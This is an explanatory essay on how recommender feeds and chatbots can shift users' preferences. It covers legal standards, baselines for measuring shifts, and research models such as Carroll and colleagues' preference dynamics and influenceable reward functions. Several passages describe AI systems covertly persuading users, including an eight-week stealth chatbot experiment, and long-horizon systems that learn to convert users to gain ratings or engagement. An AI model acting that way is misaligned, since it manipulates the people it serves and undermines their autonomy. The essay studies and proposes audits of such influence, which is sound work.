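One reply is to require consent in advance. The feed would then have had no right to change the convert, because she would have refused. But people are often poor judges of tastes they don't yet have. Someone who hates olives at 20 might refuse to become an olive lover and underestimate how much they would enjoy olives. Illness or parenthood can change what people care about so deeply that they could hardly have given informed consent beforehand.

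What a user consents to can also drift as her preferences change. Suppose her liking for gossip starts at 10 on a 100-point scale, and each month she agrees to let the feed raise it by up to 5 points. Each step seems small from where she is at the time, but after a year her liking could be at 70. If she had set a limit of 20 at the start, the feed would have had to stop there. She has to set such a limit before the feed begins to change her, and she should not be able to raise it just because she has come to like gossip more.

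Another possibility is to ask people both before and after the change. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month and, once a change has happened, whether they approve of it. Requiring approval both times would rule out the convert's case. It would also rule out pleasant surprises, as when a listener who would have refused jazz comes to love it.

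A third reply is to require endorsement under full information. We would tell the convert exactly how the feed changed her and why, and ask whether she still approves. This fits Susser and colleagues' view of autonomy, which holds that people should be able to reflect on their motives and accept them as their own. The test would probably expose the cheap-music service, whose listener might be annoyed to learn about the royalties. It works less well for the convert, who may still be glad after hearing the whole story but would be judging it by values that the feed helped to create.

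A researcher could also ask similar people who never used the feed whether they would want such a change. If they object to it but the users who changed approve, the feed probably produced the approval. That would not show that those users are wrong, since people who have listened to little jazz may not be good judges of it either.

Whichever of these replies we accept, we still have to decide whether the user's judgment before the change or after it counts. When a company profits from the change, it seems reasonable to give more weight to the earlier judgment, because the company could otherwise manufacture the approval it needs. The case for this is weaker when the user seeks out the change herself, for instance by taking a music course.

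### A large effect can be legitimate

How far an influence moves people is a poor guide to whether anything improper happened. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of a tool that warns users about manipulative chatbots, defines manipulation as covert steering toward a hidden objective. It then uses the shift in people's beliefs to judge whether the warnings help. That can work when researchers already know that the chatbot is manipulative.

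In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

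| | Shift in attitudes | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The covert chatbot is the objectionable one by the test of hidden influence, although its effect in standard deviations was about a tenth of the other's. Measuring manipulation by the size of the shift would reverse the ranking.

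The experiment does not show that secrecy makes arguments weaker. The covert chatbot could argue only when the topic came up, so one conversation devoted to the policy may have contained more argument than eight weeks of ordinary use. Velez and colleagues stress that chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations, so survey experiments that assign people to such conversations probably overstate the risk to democracies. A feed controls more of what comes up than a chatbot does, so it might have a larger covert effect.

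A small effect can still be harmful. A shift of 1 percentage point among 100 million users would change a million answers. And if secretly steering people is wrong in itself, the chatbot's steering wronged even the people whose views didn't change.

### Where the law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems under Article 5. Roughly, a regulator has to show all of the following:

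- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behavior materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People take decisions they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

These conditions combine several of the philosophers' criteria. They mention behavior and decisions but not preferences. The ban probably would not cover the cheap-music service, since a taste for inexpensive music is hardly a significant harm.

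"Purposefully" is difficult to apply to a system that nobody designed to manipulate people. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the law was final, proposes that incentives, intent and covertness could help identify purposeful techniques. Intent here would mean a systematic pattern of influence, so the software would not need to reason like a person. The paper treats covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

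Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act is broader. It forbids online platforms to design or run interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. A regulator doesn't have to prove significant harm. The law's examples include repeatedly asking users about a choice they have already made, and making it harder to cancel a service than to sign up. It is less clear how the rule would apply to a feed that slowly changes what its users enjoy without a deceptive layout. The law also requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations, which addresses hidden influence more directly. The cheap-music service would have to mention royalties if they were one of those factors.

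American courts have approached the issue through product design and harm. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a 20-year-old woman argued that using Instagram and YouTube from childhood had addicted her and worsened her mental health. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed and operated their platforms negligently and had failed to warn users adequately. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*.

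The jurors had to disregard the content of the posts and videos the plaintiff saw, because US law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. Her lawyers instead pointed to features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. They had to show that negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm, but not that it was the only cause, as Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* explains. Recommendation algorithms are harder to separate from content. Thubron's *Jury reaches verdict in social media addiction trial, finds Meta liable* lists them among the features that the case treated as potentially defective when companies tune them to maximize children's engagement.

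The verdict did not depend on whether her tastes had changed or require proof that the companies set out to addict her, although Allcott and colleagues' policy brief describes it as a finding of deliberately addictive design. Negligence means a lack of reasonable care. To award punitive damages, the jury also had to find "malice, oppression or fraud", but in California malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety. Such disregard is closer to Klenk's idea of indifference than to a plan to manipulate.

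The trial judge refused in early June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and Meta appealed in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). YouTube appealed the same month, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta settled with both plaintiffs in a second Los Angeles case in October, which left Snap as the only company expected to face trial, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). In August, Meta agreed to change Instagram and Facebook in settlements with nearly every US state and territory, worth up to $18 billion. Curley (2026), in *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*, reports that a California appeals court declined in November to revive four school districts'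 negligence and nuisance claims.

Allcott and colleagues suggest that lawmakers might have a different reason to intervene when people use social media much more than they would choose to in advance. Like prior consent, this approach gives authority to the person's earlier self, and it doesn't require proof of manipulation. It would cover someone who plans to watch for ten minutes and stays for an hour, but it might not cover the convert, who now plans to spend her evenings on gossip and does so.

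## Measuring unwanted preference shifts against a baseline

The convert's tastes might have changed during the year anyway. To measure how much the gossip feed changed them, we have to compare them with a baseline, which is how they would otherwise have developed. That baseline depends on what "otherwise" means.

Suppose her liking for gossip rose from 10 to 70 on a 100-point scale. With these invented baselines, the measured shift ranges from 5 points to 60:

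| Baseline | Liking for gossip after a year | Measured shift |
|---|---|---|
| Her starting preferences | 10 | 60 |
| Random recommendations | 30 | 40 |
| Life without this service | 65 | 5 |
| The most she would have agreed to in advance | 20 | 50 |

### A case that each baseline misjudges

Starting preferences are the simplest baseline, because the platform only has to measure them once. But every later change counts as an unwanted shift, whatever caused it. A child who joins a video app at ten and has lost interest in cartoons by fourteen would show a large shift, though most children change in this way without any app. If the feed kept the child fond of cartoons, the measure would show no shift, even though the feed had prevented a normal change.

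Random recommendations aren't chosen for a particular person, but the catalog can still influence people. If mere exposure makes people like what they see, and 60% of the catalog is gossip, a random feed will make many users fonder of gossip. A recommender that showed little gossip to a user who dislikes it would then seem to have shifted her preferences, because she would like gossip less than the baseline predicts.

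Life without the service is the baseline closest to what people mean when they say an app changed them. But someone who gives up one app may open another. In the table, the convert would have reached 65 anyway because a rival app would also have shown her gossip. If two apps promote gossip equally, each will look harmless when compared with the other.

A baseline can also be based on which changes the user would endorse, rather than on what would have happened otherwise. If the user sets limits in advance, a reluctant listener's new love of jazz would count as an unwanted shift, but if approval given afterward is enough, the gossip feed's effect would count as acceptable.

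### Estimating a course that nobody observed

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues propose estimating preference shifts before a platform launches a new recommender. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect records of the lists that past recommenders showed and the items people chose.
2. Train a neural network to take a user's history and estimate the user's preferences at the next step. The estimate is a set of probabilities, since many preferences could fit the same history.
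3. Combine the estimate with an assumed choice rule to predict which item the user will pick from the next list. Adjust the network until its predictions fit the real choices.
4. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, let it produce a list, simulate the user's choice, add both to the history, and repeat. Average the results over many runs.

The network learns how preferences move, which the researchers call preference dynamics, without ever observing a preference. The choice rule makes this possible by linking preferences to choices:

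P(choosing an item) is proportional to (its share of the list) × exp(β × its value to the user)

A larger β means that people choose what they value more consistently.

An older recommender may already have changed the preferences of long-standing users. For these users, a second network estimates their initial preferences from their later choices. The method then simulates how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. In the researchers' tests, this was generally less accurate than forecasting future preferences.

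Ideally, the researchers would use a baseline of how people's preferences would develop if they had access to all content and could take it all in. No such people exist, so the researchers use a random recommender instead and call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". They treat these shifts as fairly safe rather than ideal, and suggest investigating any recommender whose effects differ a lot from these shifts.

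### The distance formula

An item's value to a user comes from matching lists of tastes and features, as in the models of Curmei and colleagues. The distance between the actual course of preferences and the baseline is

D = sum over all steps of (value of the chosen item under actual preferences − value of the same item under baseline preferences)

averaged over the courses that preferences and choices might take.

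Here is an invented example with two items:

| | Value of a cooking video | Value of a football clip |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences under the recommender | 8 | 2 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 5 | 5 |

If the user watches two cooking videos, D = (8 − 5) + (8 − 5) = 6. The user also likes football much less than before, but this doesn't affect D because they watched no football. If they watch one video of each kind, D = (8 − 5) + (2 − 5) = 0, the same as for a user whose tastes match the baseline. The formula therefore measures how much more people value what they choose than they would have under the baseline, which is not quite the same as how far their tastes have moved.

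Adding up every step does have an advantage over comparing only the start and the end. A recommender like the momentum recommender could lead a user's tastes in a circle, and comparing only the start and the end would show no change.

### The simulated result

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. They compared a short-sighted recommender, which aims for immediate engagement, with a long-horizon one, which also aims for later engagement. They trained a third, also long-horizon, with a penalty for moving users away from their starting preferences or from how those preferences would shift naturally. The table shows how much users valued the items they chose, judged by each set of preferences.

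| Preferences used to value the items | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Penalized long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' actual preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preference shifts | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum, as published | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender scored 35% worse on the sum than the short-sighted one, and the short-sighted one scored 40% worse than the penalized one. The long-horizon recommender scored highest on engagement alone (the first row).

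The distances from natural shifts, calculated from the table, are 8.58 for the long-horizon recommender (7.49 + 1.09), 3.70 for the short-sighted one and 0.71 for the penalized one. The penalized recommender's distance from starting preferences is −0.93 because users' original preferences would have rated its items higher than their current preferences did. An ordinary distance can't be negative, which is another reason not to interpret D as the amount of change.

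The penalized recommender's high score is also less impressive because the researchers trained it to maximize the same sum they used to judge it, with equal weight on all three parts. The result shows that the penalty works as intended, but not that users are better off.

### What the result depends on

The simulated users' tastes were points on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. The researchers made users choose more consistently as their tastes approached 80 or 270 degrees. This effect was strongest at 270, so a recommender could gain engagement by moving users there, and the long-horizon recommender did. Under random recommendations, most users drifted toward 80 degrees. The simulation's design therefore built in both the incentive to manipulate users and the "natural" course of their preferences. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would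 act on such incentives, and that not all real settings will be like this.

The simulated users also tended to adopt whichever preferences would bring them more engagement from the feed they expected, a rule adapted from an economic model. They had to pick an item from every list and could not close the app.

The data were also unusually favorable. Half came from a recommender that behaved like the random baseline 80% of the time, whereas real platforms show few random items. Even so, the learned model badly underestimated the size of the shift. For the long-horizon recommender, it estimated the distance from natural shifts at 3.53, less than half the true 8.58. However, it correctly ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one. An auditor might therefore use such a model to compare two recommenders, but should not rely on its estimate of how far either one moves people.

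The assumed choice rule affects what counts as a shift. If a user starts choosing cooking videos more often, a model with a fixed β will give a higher estimate of how much they value cooking. If β can vary, that estimate might stay the same, with more consistent choices explaining the change. The log alone is also not enough to separate tastes from beliefs or habits, so the penalty might apply to a recommender that had only taught people something true.

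### When every version of a person has a different goal

Even perfect knowledge of how preferences change would not tell designers what a system should aim for. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem by assuming such knowledge. They extend the Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that acts step by step to earn rewards. Their version has these parts:

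- s, the state of the world, and a, the system's action
- θ, the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the current ones and the action
- R<sub>θ</sub>(s, a, s′), how a person in state θ rates what happened

The system can therefore change the standard by which the person judges it. In one of the researchers' examples, Bob would hate a system that showed him conspiracy theories, and he rates the first one −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him. The researchers prove, under some simplifying conditions, that a system that plans far enough ahead will change a person if the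 changed person would give higher average ratings in the long run than the unchanged person could.

In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a character named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate that life.

The researchers compare eight aims a system could have. They measure influence against what would happen if the system did nothing, so "natural" now refers to that baseline instead of a random recommender.

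| Aim | Whose ratings count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The system converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays off even in one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | The system still makes Derek a poet, and it gives up on helping people improve beyond the natural course |
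| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter the natural course | Often the system can only do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | The system shows clickbait, because its cost comes later |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, which the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose the version, and serving it may still change the person |
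| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | One objecting version can block a change |

ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal. It allows a way of acting only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing:

expected total rating by θ of acting ≥ expected total rating by θ of doing nothing, for every θ

Among the options that pass, the system picks one where no version of the person could do better without another doing worse. Suppose a music service could introduce a listener to jazz. Compared with doing nothing, her present self would rate this 5 points better and a jazz-loving self 20 points better, but a self who had come to dislike jazz would rate it 1 point worse. Because of that last rating, the service would have to do nothing. The rule that prevents Bob's conversion would therefore also prevent a good deal of teaching.

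The aims that put no limit on influence can reward changes like Bob's, but strict limits also rule out welcome changes. We can't tell from the numbers alone which changes are welcome. Carroll, Foote and colleagues note that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematics. For instance, the −100 might represent a patient's dread of exercise, and the +100 the pleasure of someone who has become fit.

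Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would judge how a person's values develop over time. That development should stay coherent, well informed and protected from manipulation, the person should approve of it on reflection, and it should leave them more capable. These standards might distinguish the patient from Bob, but people would have to agree on what each one means before anyone could measure it.

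### Barrier-to-exit on Amazon

In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023), Rystrøm tried to measure influence using about 51 million Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. The measure, barrier-to-exit, is meant to capture how much effort it takes for a system to recognize that a user's preference has changed. Rakova and Chowdhury introduced it in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019), where they applied it to MovieLens film ratings.

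Rystrøm first calculates a score for each reader, category and period:

score = sum over the books rated of (relevance to the category × stars given)

A reader's upper and lower thresholds are the recent average score plus and minus two standard deviations. When a reader's score goes from above the upper threshold to below the lower one, the barrier is the sum of the scores in between. If a reader's thriller scores run 20, 12, 10, 8 and 2, and only the first and last lie outside the thresholds, the barrier is 12 + 10 + 8 = 30.

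After adjusting for how much people rated and for differences between readers and categories, Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over 20 years. Rystrøm concludes that it became harder for the readers in the study to change their preferences, but says the paper offers no "smoking gun" for manipulation.

Barrier-to-exit measures rating behavior, which is only weakly linked to preference. If someone gives five thrillers 4 stars each in one period and rates only one thriller in the next, also with 4 stars, their star total for thrillers falls from 20 to 4, even if they like thrillers as much as before. A reader who slowly loses interest will have a higher barrier than one who loses it quickly, even if neither ever looks at a recommendation. Ratings also cover only a small part of what people do on Amazon, whose recommendations probably depend more on purchases and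 browsing.

The measure also leaves out the people who matter most, anyone a recommender might have trapped completely, because it can be calculated only for readers who moved away from a category. The analysis covers about 50,000 of roughly 15 million reviewers, or about 1 in 300 (the paper gives 0.1%, which doesn't match its totals). Its only baseline is Amazon's early years, which have few observations, so the trend could reflect changes in Amazon's customers or in how they rate books.

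### Recent attempts on deployed systems

Several studies from 2026 include the kind of comparison a baseline needs, but they don't measure whether tastes changed. The largest, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), analyzes a Netflix experiment that ran from February to April 2025. Of 8.5 million subscribers, some kept a frozen version of the recommender for 60 days, while the others received each improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements increased viewing and reliance on recommendations, and shifted viewing from the biggest hits toward moderately popular titles.

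Netflix runs such tests periodically, so it already has a partial baseline. But both groups had personalized recommendations, and the comparison measures only the effect of two months of improvements. It wouldn't show a change in taste that years of recommendations had caused in both groups. The researchers explain the results with a model in which better recommendations find titles people already prefer, and they didn't test whether those preferences changed.

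In *When Category Means Move*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary and randomly inserted videos on Kuaishou, using KuaiRand data from 2022. Both sets covered the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. The average watch ratio, roughly the share of a video that people watched, was 0.336 in the ordinary feed and 0.133 for random insertions. This gap probably reflects how videos were selected for the ordinary feed rather than a shift in preferences. Because the random videos appeared within personalized feeds, they provide a baseline for how people respond to a video, but not for how their tastes would develop under a random feed.

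Gauthier and colleagues came closer because they surveyed opinions as well as behavior, but the chronological feed still reflected the algorithm's influence through the accounts people followed. About 85% of participants said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time, so the measured effects are probably smaller than they would have been with full compliance.

Park had the preferences that news readers had set in their own profiles, which most logs lack. But the data contain only the current profiles, without earlier versions or the dates of changes. If the app had kept that history, Park could have compared how readers' stated preferences changed over time with what the app showed them.

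### What an audit could report now

A platform, or an auditor with access to its systems, could already report the following:

- **Exposure:** each topic's share of the feed under the current recommender, a frozen one and a random one.
- **Response:** how often people take up randomly inserted items on each topic, at the start and end of a period.
- **Ratings of fixed items:** how people randomly assigned to different feeds rate the same few items, with no predicted ratings on display.
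- **Persistence:** how much of any difference between the groups remains after all of them have had the same feed for several months.
- **Responsiveness:** how many times a user has to skip a topic before the feed stops serving it. Auditors could measure this with test accounts. It keeps the useful idea behind barrier-to-exit without requiring anyone's preferences to change.

None of these requires deciding which tastes are good. If people on the current recommender rated the same gossip videos half a point higher than people on a frozen one, the auditor could report that difference and its uncertainty. The auditor would still need the tests that rule out beliefs, habits and the other explanations before attributing the difference to taste.

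To call the difference unwanted, someone has to choose the baseline and decide how large a shift is acceptable. They also have to decide whether a new liking for cooking can make up for a lost liking for football, and whether a user's approval counts before the change, after it or both times. The distance formula and the penalty based on it already build in some of these choices, for example by giving equal weight to starting preferences and natural shifts.

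An auditor could report the shift against several baselines, as in the convert's table, to avoid relying on a single disputed one. If a law limits such shifts, regulators should fix the baseline before anyone sees the results. Otherwise the company behind the gossip feed could choose life without the service as the baseline and report a shift of 5 points instead of 60.
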